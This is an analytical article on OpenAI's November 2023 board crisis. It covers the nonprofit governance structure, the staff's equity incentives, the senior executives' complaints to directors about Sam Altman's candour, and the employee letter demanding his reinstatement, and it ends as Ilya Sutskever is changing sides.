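# Staff Dissent and Conformity in OpenAI's November 2023 Board Crisis

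## OpenAI in 2023: who held power and how staff could object

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Senior colleagues had privately raised doubts with directors about his honesty and conduct. Three days after the dismissal, nearly all the staff, including some of those colleagues, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. By 22 November Altman was set to return, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

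### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation with no shareholders. Its research needed far more computing power than its founders had planned for, so it created a subsidiary that it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors in the subsidiary could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first round was 100 times their investment. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. The subsidiary's first legal duty was to the Charter, OpenAI's published statement of how it would pursue its mission of making artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most work) benefit all of humanity. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

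OpenAI later added more layers, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* described shortly before OpenAI replaced the structure in October 2025. The nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit side, while a holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in the operating company at the bottom. By late 2023, OpenAI had raised some $13 billion and was reportedly taking in revenue at a rate above $1.6 billion a year, according to LegalTech News (2024), yet no investor had a seat on the board. As Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis, OpenAI's investors had little of the power that shareholders of an ordinary company have to vote out directors whose decisions they dislike.

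How far the directors could disregard investors is less settled than the company's paperwork suggests. Delaware courts hold nonprofit directors to standards they developed for business corporations, which require directors to inform themselves before they decide and to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Lawyers writing in LegalTech News doubted that the law lets a board serve "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the people who finance and staff its subsidiary. OpenAI later took the stricter view that its old structure did not let the board directly consider financiers' interests, and gave this as one reason for a new structure. On either reading, the directors did not owe their seats to investors or staff. The power to enforce their duty to the charitable purpose lay with the state attorneys general, a safeguard that Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring,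 wanted to keep.

### Six directors, four votes

Three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a robotics entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had no board seat, but the board made her interim chief executive on the day it dismissed Altman.

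OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 lists the outside directors as unpaid and working about three hours a week. Their knowledge of the company therefore depended heavily on what executives and staff chose to tell them. According to the dates in the filing, the board had nine members at the start of the year, when a majority was five votes. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left between February and May and were not replaced, which reduced the majority to four votes. The three remaining outside directors could remove Altman only if a director who worked at OpenAI voted with them.

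OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's registry of charities, show how four directors could dismiss Altman without warning. The directors were also the corporation's "members", a position with some of the powers that shareholders have elsewhere. A majority of the members could remove any director, with or without cause, by signing a written consent, without a meeting or prior notice. Only the board could dismiss the chief executive, and it had to either hold a meeting, with at least 48 hours' notice to every director even if notice was given by telephone or email, or get every director's written agreement. Either step would have alerted Altman. But if four members first removed Altman and Brockman from the board by written consent, they would make up the whole board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive within minutes by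 unanimous written agreement.

That is a reading of the 2016 text, which had probably changed by 2023, since it allowed at most seven directors and OpenAI listed eight in 2019. The central arrangement remained, however. In its filing for 2023, OpenAI told the tax authority that the directors were still the members and still elected the board, and that it had made no significant change to its governing documents since the previous filing. It also gave 19 November, two days after the announcement, as Altman's and Brockman's last day as directors, which conflicts with its other accounts. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and an expert witness for Elon Musk in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, likewise found that a simple majority of the nonprofit's board had been enough to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it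 harder to fire* (2026) reports that the threshold rose in October 2025 to two-thirds of the for-profit company's non-employee directors.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for the new board, also concluded that the earlier directors had acted within their "broad discretion". According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm criticised the process, which had a shortened timetable, no advance notice to key stakeholders, no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond.

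### Pay that staff could rarely turn into money

The directors had strong legal authority over Altman but a weaker hold on the staff, partly because of how OpenAI paid its employees. Alongside a salary, employees received profit participation units, which Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe as essentially rights to future profits. For many employees, the units were worth more than the salary. A unit of this kind has no liquidation value when the company grants it, so the holder gains only if the company grows, and generally has to stay in the job for a set period to keep it. According to guides for job candidates, new hires could not sell their units during their first two years, and a unit's growth stopped at ten times its original value, so a grant of $2 million could never fetch more than $20 million.

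The units were not listed on any stock exchange, and staff could not offer them to buyers on their own. To get cash, they relied on tender offers, which were sales arranged by the company in which outside investors bought units from employees. OpenAI decided when to hold one and who could take part. It had completed one earlier in 2023, and in October it was negotiating another at a valuation of $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is in Talks to Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2023). Allocations were not yet final. By the weekend after the dismissal, the sale, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, was in its last stages and could have closed the following month, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed.

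The price was about three times investors' April valuation of roughly $28 billion, according to HRKatha's *No change in OpenAI's tender offer plan for employees* (2023). The sale involved no new equity, so the money would go to the sellers, not to OpenAI. Investors had committed up to $1 billion, according to Ben's Bites' *Open AI share sale will continue*. Spread evenly over about 770 employees, that would be about $1.3 million each, but this is only a rough guide because other holders could sell too and recent hires may have had nothing they were free to sell.

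Employees could thus expect a large payment within weeks, which depended on investors' confidence in a company that Altman led. His dismissal put the payment in doubt. After his return the sale went ahead, with staff able to opt in until 5 January 2024, and it closed that February at the same $86 billion valuation, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported. The lawyers in LegalTech News thought it understandable that employees would oppose any board decision that disrupted such an opportunity. This motive is plausible and was shared among employees, but it doesn't establish why any particular person sided with Altman, since someone who admired him and someone who only wanted the sale to close would both have had reason to do so.

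### Voice, exit and silence

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) offers terms for telling such cases apart. When an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse, people can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. For an employee, voice means telling people with power about a problem or pressing them to change course. Exit here also includes threatening to leave. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most may go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. A mass threat to resign, like the one OpenAI's staff made, combines exit and voice by using the possibility of leaving to press for change.

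Whether people speak up depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisational behaviour, defined psychological safety in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) as a belief shared by a team's members that the team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, Edmondson found that teams with more psychological safety did more asking, checking and error-reporting, which help groups learn. Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion, because people in a close-knit group may be less willing to disagree. Affection for colleagues or for a leader is therefore poor evidence that dissent is safe.

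In *Organizational Silence* (2000), a theoretical article, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described the opposite condition, in which employees widely withhold what they know about problems because they have come to believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. They traced this belief largely to managers who fear criticism and treat agreement as a sign that the organisation is healthy. Such silence can be selective, so staff at a research laboratory may debate experiments openly but say nothing about the chief executive.

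Preference falsification is stating in public a view that one does not hold in private, because of social or career pressure. It goes further than staying silent, which only hides an opinion. In the economist Timur Kuran's account, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), people deciding what to say weigh the outcome they want, the rewards and penalties that others attach to each answer, and the satisfaction of being honest. One voice among hundreds hardly affects the outcome, so the choice is often between protecting one's reputation and being honest. Each person who gives in adds to the pressure on the next, and a group can become nearly unanimous in public even though many of its members do not privately hold the view.

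Showing that someone falsified a preference requires evidence of what that person privately wanted, which a private complaint does not quite provide. An employee may believe that the chief executive lies and still prefer the chief executive's return to the collapse of the company. Signing a letter calling for that return would be an honest choice between bad options, unless the letter also praised qualities the signer did not believe the chief executive had.

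The risks of speaking also depend on who hears it and whether the employee is criticising or supporting the boss. An employee who complains privately to someone above the boss relies on that person's discretion. The employee may face no consequences if the complaint stays secret, but may lose assignments, promotion or the job if it leaks while the boss remains in charge. Public criticism exposes the employee immediately and cannot be taken back if the boss wins. Public support for the boss is usually the least risky of these acts. At OpenAI it still carried some risk in the days after Altman's dismissal, because the directors who had removed him were still legally in charge, but the risk shrank with every colleague who joined in, and those who held out became more conspicuous. A complaint made at real risk is therefore better evidence of belief than a signature given at little risk, though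 a complainant may also have ambitions or grudges.

### Where a complaint about Altman could go

An ordinary grievance at OpenAI went up through management to Altman, the chief executive. Under the 2016 bylaws, the chief executive supervised the other officers, and only the board ranked above him. The bylaws gave employees no procedure for taking a concern to the board. They did protect directors who acted on one, by letting them rely in good faith on information from officers or employees. Directors also had the right to inspect the corporation's books and records. The bylaws did not require a director to keep an employee's name from Altman or Brockman, who were also directors.

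The board also had an audit committee, and the bylaws barred all staff, including the chief executive, from serving on it. That would have made it a natural place to send a complaint about Altman, but its listed tasks concerned hiring accountants and reviewing their work.

OpenAI reported on its 2023 tax filing, which Altman signed in November 2024, that it had a written whistleblower policy. The filing does not include the policy's text or show who received reports, whether employees could report anonymously, or how reports about the chief executive were handled. It also does not show whether the policy existed by 17 November or only by the end of the year. It is unclear whom the policy covered, because the nonprofit that filed the return reported two employees in 2023, and nearly everyone at OpenAI worked for its subsidiaries. In March 2024, OpenAI announced the creation of an anonymous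 hotline for all employees and contractors as one of several governance improvements, which implies that staff had nothing equivalent during the crisis.

An employee could take a complaint outside the company by writing to an attorney general or talking to a journalist, or could resign. An attorney general had authority over the charity's purpose but no obvious reason to take up a complaint about a manager's candour. An employee who resigned gave up any unearned units, and OpenAI's departure papers put even earned units at risk. The term on earned units became public only in May 2024.

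The only remaining option was to approach individual directors informally, but most employees had no working relationship with the three outside directors. The three they met at work were Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman resigned in solidarity within hours of Altman's dismissal.

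## How senior staff took their concerns to the board, 2022 to November 2023

In a document dated 30 September 2022, more than a year before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, set out what she thought was wrong with the way he ran the company. She apparently gave it to him directly. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reported its contents from evidence in the 2026 trial.

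Most of what Murati wrote concerned how work got done. She wrote that constant panic over projects and people caused "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast because priorities kept changing. By her account, Altman would tell her that a team was too slow, but also that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to bring his worries to her because she kept hearing about them from other people. She also wrote that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman didn't mind how it got there. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reports that Musk's lawyers later claimed in a court filing that Microsoft had demanded that figure before it would commit another $10 billion.

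Field quotes no accusation of dishonesty from the document. Murati apparently gave the blunt criticism directly to Altman, and she still held the same job a year later. But Sutskever later gave directors a memo that alleged Altman had retaliated against her, in a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". The memo discussed meetings between Altman and Murati that Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, attended. Sutskever testified on 1 October 2025 that he had never asked Yoon about those meetings, according to the partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. The memo also reproduced a review of Altman by Murati, which may or may not be the 2022 document.

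### Warnings from further down

Other employees reached directors by chance or by email. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, an employee asked a director whether the board knew about it. Toner testified that she first learned of the release this way, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. According to other coverage of her testimony, she found out from screenshots on Twitter. The two accounts may describe the same day.

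A New Yorker investigation, which *Under Oath* in Futurism dates to April 2026, described two more cases. In December 2022 an employee pulled Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked if she had heard about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of a new model there without completing a required safety review, and Altman had not mentioned it in hours of briefing. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the safety researcher Jan Leike emailed directors that OpenAI was "going off the rails on its mission" and was ranking safety behind both products and research into more capable models.

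Leike later complained to Murati that his team was not getting the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. She told him to stop pressing the point because the promise had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it shortchanged the team. If the account is right, Murati discouraged a complaint from below in the same year that she passed her own complaints upwards.

### The Sutskever memos

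Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was, in his words, "not obviously friendly with Sam". He didn't know Toner or McCauley well and saw them about as often as the board met, but in autumn 2023 he approached Toner with serious concerns about Altman. According to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's (2026) courtroom reporting in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner called that conversation the starting point of the dismissal.

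That October, Altman was unhappy with Toner for co-writing a paper that seemed to favour Anthropic, a rival laboratory, over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, "at least at one point", supported her leaving. He may have meant it, since he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, or he may have been agreeing with Altman while hoping to remove him. It is unclear from the transcript which is true, or whether Sutskever had already confided in Toner.

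After several discussions, either Adam D'Angelo or the three outside directors together asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He produced a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever later testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination".

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. So did some of the allegations, which he passed on without checking. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Altman has denied in depositions that Y Combinator fired him. The claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Greg Brockman also came from Murati.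 Asked why he had not spoken to the people the memo named, Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed Murati. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

Sutskever did have some first-hand knowledge. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run, which he regarded as lying. Murati has since repeated under oath the memo's most specific allegation, about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, so that claim no longer depends on Sutskever's account.

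News reports of the trial describe a 52-page memo, while the New Yorker wrote of "some seventy pages" of Slack messages, personnel documents and explanatory text. The 52 pages are the memo on Altman alone. Sutskever testified that he also sent the board a similar memo criticising Brockman, and the New Yorker's figure probably covers the material for both. If so, the Brockman memo would be somewhat under twenty pages long, although no one has published its length.

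According to the New Yorker, the material included pictures taken with a mobile phone, "apparently to avoid detection on company devices". The magazine inferred that reason, which Sutskever does not give in the published parts of his testimony. He did say that he sent the memos as disappearing messages because he worried they would leak. Pressed on what he feared would happen if they did, he called it "a generalized concern", but an unnamed director who received the memos told the New Yorker that he "was terrified". Sutskever did not send the memos to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions about his conduct] disappear".

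Heath found that executives' text messages during the crisis implied that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI equity. Sutskever testified that on the day after the dismissal he was not worried about losing it. In the published passages of his testimony, nobody asked him whether he had worried about it while preparing the memos.

The public knew the memos existed before it knew what they contained. *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) was among the first to report Sutskever's sworn description of them, a month after he gave it. The New Yorker's reporters then reviewed the memos. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever confirmed in person at the May 2026 trial that he had written the memo about Altman.

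### What Toner said the executives told the board

The public first heard of these complaints in December 2023, when the Washington Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had approached the board that autumn. Unnamed people the Post described as familiar with the board's thinking said the leaders had accused Altman of being psychologically abusive to employees and pitting them against each other.

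Toner gave the first detailed account under her own name on 28 May 2024, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said two executives "suddenly" began telling directors, mostly in October 2023, about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. By her account, they said they couldn't trust him and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere, and they used the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead the company to artificial general intelligence, did not believe he could or would change, and saw no point in giving him feedback or trying to work through the problems. They also sent screenshots and other documents as examples of him lying to and manipulating people.

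Toner did not name the two, and she said they had since tried to minimise what they had told the board. Her testimony two years later leaves little doubt that they were Sutskever and Murati. She testified that concerns from two members of Altman's "inner management team" had contributed to the dismissal, and that Murati's conversations with directors had been a significant factor. It is still unknown which of them spoke of psychological abuse. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, two earlier critics of Altman, including Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei, had also described his tactics as psychological abuse.

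Most of what Toner told the podcast, however, concerned the board's own dealings with Altman. She said that for years he had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She gave these examples:

- The board got no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter.
- Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
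- He repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those worked.
- After her paper came out, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

Toner said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each case, but that over the years the four directors who dismissed him concluded they could not believe what he told them.

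Depositions that the court unsealed before the trial gave more detail. Toner testified that the ownership of the fund emerged only after D'Angelo heard questions at a dinner about its conflicts of interest and emailed the board to ask how it worked. In April 2023, she said, Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest that did not meet the standard the directors had agreed on. She suspected that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented her as believing that Toner should obviously leave, and that this was one of the reasons the board dismissed him.

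The accounts agree on many points, but they come from a small circle of people. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley described "buckets of concerns" at the trial and said the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. She was also relaying what other people had told her. The Washington Post's sources may have been directors or people close to them. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, so several directors' recollections of that evidence do not independently confirm it.

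### Management, candour and safety

Murati gave a narrower account of her complaints than Toner had. In her recorded deposition, which jurors watched in May 2026, she said her criticism was "completely management related" and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her. She said her issue with him was "Sam creating chaos", not safety. According to her, he told one person one thing and another the opposite, put off controversial decisions and said what people wanted to hear. She agreed that he had set executives against each other.

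Even so, Murati's clearest example concerned a safety procedure. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go before the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reported that she answered "No" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, whose account did not match Altman's. In a written reply quoted by The New Yorker, Kwon said he was "confused where sam got that impression". Murati then made sure the panel reviewed the model.

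The episode fits all three descriptions. If Murati's account is right, Altman made a false statement about a safety rule, and a manager had to spend time correcting it. The episode is not evidence that OpenAI released an unreviewed model. Musk's lawyer told an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, but Murati's testimony contradicts this. Sutskever, who had put the incident in his memo, admitted that he did not know whether the review had taken place. An OpenAI representative told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal".

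The directors' reasons concerned safety more than Murati's did. McCauley agreed under oath that six matters had contributed to the decision. One was Altman's statement that the safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner had asked for the paperwork and, according to the New Yorker, found that the most controversial features had not been approved. The others were the test in India, the launch of ChatGPT, the remark about Toner, the GPT-4 Turbo statement and the failure to add a safety expert to the board, for which Toner partly blamed Altman. In five of the six, the complaint was that Altman had said something untrue or not told the board something. McCauley mentioned the executives' screenshots only in connection with GPT-4 Turbo.

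Unlike Murati, Sutskever did not separate his concerns about Altman's leadership from safety. He told another director that he didn't think Altman should have "his finger on the button", and argued in the memos that conduct like Altman's made it harder to build artificial general intelligence safely. He made the same connection at the trial, according to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026). The two executives could therefore hand over the same screenshots for different reasons. This evidence does not establish that Murati was a safety whistleblower. But the dismissal was more than a quarrel over management style, because the directors doubted Altman's word and so could not supervise him.

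### Altman's replies

Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty when he testified on 12 May 2026. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and said he was unaware of some of the accusations. He said there had been "misunderstandings", but "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal and described the events of 2023 as an "incredible betrayal".

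Altman told the New Yorker that the criticism stemmed from his having been, especially early in his career, "too much of a conflict avoider". People on a call after the dismissal told the magazine that the directors had pressed him to admit a pattern of deception and that he had answered, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he didn't recall the exchange, and suggested that he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. A director who heard the remark took it as an admission that he lied and would not stop. Sue Yoon, a former director, was milder, saying that Altman was not a schemer but could talk himself into believing his own shifting sales pitches.

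A wish to avoid conflict would explain much of what Murati described, since a manager who dislikes confrontation may well tell two rivals what each wants to hear. It explains less well the directors' complaint that Altman misquoted one of them to build support for removing another, because that would have started a conflict. Altman's general denial doesn't resolve the individual incidents, several of which are documented. For conversations that left no written record, it remains his word against that of people who had decided to remove him.

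### The reported letter from researchers

On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that they believed could threaten humanity. Its two unnamed sources said the letter was one item on a longer list of grievances. They linked it to a project called Q*, which had solved school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and another unnamed person told The Verge that the board never received one about such a breakthrough.

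Evidence that has emerged since then gives the story little support. Neither the six matters McCauley confirmed nor the reasons Toner gave on the podcast involve a technical breakthrough. Leike's email shows that at least one researcher did warn directors about safety in 2023, but he was objecting to the company's priorities.

### Secrecy and fear

Much of the secrecy of autumn 2023 has a simpler explanation than executives being afraid to speak. Directors who intend to dismiss a chief executive usually hide it from him, especially when he is a fellow director. Toner said they told almost no one because Altman would have done everything in his power to stop them, and Sutskever gave a similar reason for keeping the memo from him. Both were worried that Altman would defeat the attempt, which is different from expecting him to punish people for raising a problem.

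Toner's remark that the executives had not felt comfortable speaking earlier and the alleged retaliation against Murati are better evidence of low psychological safety. But Toner was reporting other people's feelings, and Sutskever had not spoken to Yoon, the obvious witness to the alleged retaliation. Murati told the New Yorker that "the board sought feedback" and that she had given it. That sounds more like answering a question than overcoming fear, especially since she had apparently already criticised Altman directly in writing.

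The evidence is stronger that the executives thought speaking to Altman was useless. Toner said they saw no point in giving him more feedback, and Murati testified that the problems continued after he returned to the company. The futility that Morrison and Milliken described would explain why Murati, who had once complained directly to Altman, later took her evidence to a colleague and to directors.

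Most of this evidence comes from two executives, too few to show what their colleagues believed about the risks of speaking up. In his memo, Sutskever suggested that directors speak to two other senior employees, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. Their answers might have shown how widely colleagues shared the distrust or the fear. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether anyone had acted on these suggestions and had never discussed them with the other directors.

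## The employee letter and the pressure to sign, 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI's employees learned of Altman's dismissal from a public announcement on Friday 17 November. The directors wrote that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. According to the New Yorker, they were following legal advice in keeping the announcement short. They had ended his employment and named Murati interim chief executive in a document they signed the day before, Field reported.

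### From the announcement to Altman's return

Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race when Sutskever invited him to a video call and read him a brief statement. Brockman told staff by email that he was resigning. At an all-hands meeting that afternoon, employees asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a coup. He rejected the word and said the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission, according to press accounts at the time. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor, quit the same day in solidarity.

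Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then sent staff a memo, quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). He blamed Altman's firing on "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out malfeasance or anything to do with the company's safety practices. Several of the directors' reasons did concern what Altman had told them about safety reviews, but staff could reasonably conclude from the memo that the directors had no serious case.

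Altman and Brockman spent the weekend negotiating for their jobs. Hundreds of employees joined a campaign on X, posting hearts to show support for Altman's return. On Sunday Altman posted a photograph of himself wearing a visitor's badge at OpenAI's headquarters. That night Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return, and the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

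Some employees stayed up all night debating what to do, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* (2023). Dozens of them, along with Murati, posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Around midnight Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. Time-stamped headlines in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* (2023) put this news at 12:17 a.m. on Monday in San Francisco and the first report of the employee letter at 6:49 a.m.

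By Wednesday 22 November the directors had agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, and Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined the board. The departing directors insisted on an outside investigation of the allegations against Altman, and this became the WilmerHale review.

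### What staff wrote to the board

The employees praised OpenAI's models and its safety work, then accused the directors of jeopardising all of it. They wrote that the directors lacked the competence to oversee the company, had negotiated in bad faith and had never given written evidence for their allegations despite many requests. They also objected that the board had replaced Murati after two days and had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

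Sutskever confirmed the substance of that last charge in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. Executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her wording as even more direct. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at the time was "definitely" no. Toner's position was defensible for a director whose legal duty was to the mission, but unlikely to reassure people whose jobs depended on the company.

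The complaint about evidence was fair from the point of view of most staff, but Sutskever and Murati, who had given the directors written evidence, also signed the letter. The signers wrote that "we all unexpectedly learned of your decision", which was untrue of Sutskever, who had helped make it.

In their letter, the employees did not vouch for Altman's honesty or deny that he had misled the board. An employee who distrusted him but wanted him back could therefore sign without saying anything false about him.

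The signers demanded that all the current directors resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Hurd had left the board earlier that year. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had positions for everyone. The next sentence was firmer, "We will take this step imminently", but the signers set no date and did not hand in their notice. The wording let employees sign the threat without promising to carry it out.

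### How the count rose

About 500 people had signed the letter when it became public, and the journalist Kara Swisher reported 505. Maginative recorded more than 650 signatures at 11:45 am and more than 700 at 2:11 pm, apparently in Eastern time. By 5:10 pm Eastern the number was 738, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave a total of 747 by the end of the day, while other reports gave 745.

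Most of these figures differ because outlets counted a growing list at different times. The size of the workforce was also approximate. Swisher reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed, or 72%, but the share is 66% if the workforce was the more commonly cited 770. In 2026, Field gave a figure of more than 750 signatures, which is higher than the counts published on the day and is probably a loose rounding. If 747 of 770 employees signed, that is 97%, and 23 did not.

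The speed of the signing is harder to interpret. The final text mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary, so the employees must have finished it after Nadella's announcement, which came less than seven hours before the first report that they had signed. They may have collected names for an earlier draft. The roughly 240 people who signed later on Monday were not necessarily more reluctant than the first 500, since some were presumably asleep when the others signed.

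### How Murati came to sign

The directors had chosen Murati to run the company, but she spent the weekend helping Altman, whom they had dismissed. The two exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours, starting early on Sunday evening. Altman asked whether the board's discussions looked "directionally good or bad", and Murati answered, "Directionally very bad." Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. This is probably Universal Time, or early Sunday evening in San Francisco, because Murati then told Altman that the directors wanted a new chief executive "in place tonight".

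She also told him that the directors had explained to her why he couldn't be chief executive. She hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. When the board stood by its decision in a statement on Sunday, she apparently told Nadella that she was not putting her name to the statement.

During the same exchange, Altman asked if it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Altman therefore knew about a letter before the directors received it, and discussed its timing with one of the executives who signed. The staff protest was connected to his campaign to return, though the exchange doesn't establish that he wrote the letter or organised the signatures.

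Field calls Murati the very first signatory and the New Yorker wrote that she "eventually" signed, but both can be right. The letter refers to her replacement by Shear and to Microsoft's new unit, so she cannot have signed its final version until more than two days after the dismissal. But she did not sign late compared with her colleagues. Reuters named her as a signatory when about 500 staff had signed, in a report published by The Star as *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023). Being listed first may also reflect her rank rather than the order in which people signed.

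According to Robertson and colleagues, Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she wanted Altman back. She said the board's process had not been trustworthy or transparent. That objection is compatible with her earlier complaints about Altman.

Toner was less charitable. She testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and had wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve as interim chief executive, without seeing that her own support would legitimize it. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The texts give less support to Toner's claim that Murati was waiting than to her claim that Murati didn't recognize her own influence. By Sunday evening, Murati was working for Altman's return.

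She may also have had reason to fear for her reputation. According to the New Yorker, Altman told her around this time that his allies were digging up damaging material about his opponents, including her. The magazine cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the conversation, and Altman said he did not recall it. If the account is accurate, she was under threat from Altman's side while she held the job, when the directors needed her more than anyone else to reassure staff.

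### How Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever had misjudged how staff would react to the dismissal. He testified that he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He also disagreed with the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. Toner told the board about it on the Saturday or Sunday. Sutskever did not know which side had made the first approach. He was "very unhappy" about the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

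Altman's allies worked to win Sutskever over. Brockman's wife, Anna, pleaded with him at the office to reconsider, telling him he was a good person who could fix this. Early on Monday, Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. When Scott asked if it was real this time, she replied, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition."

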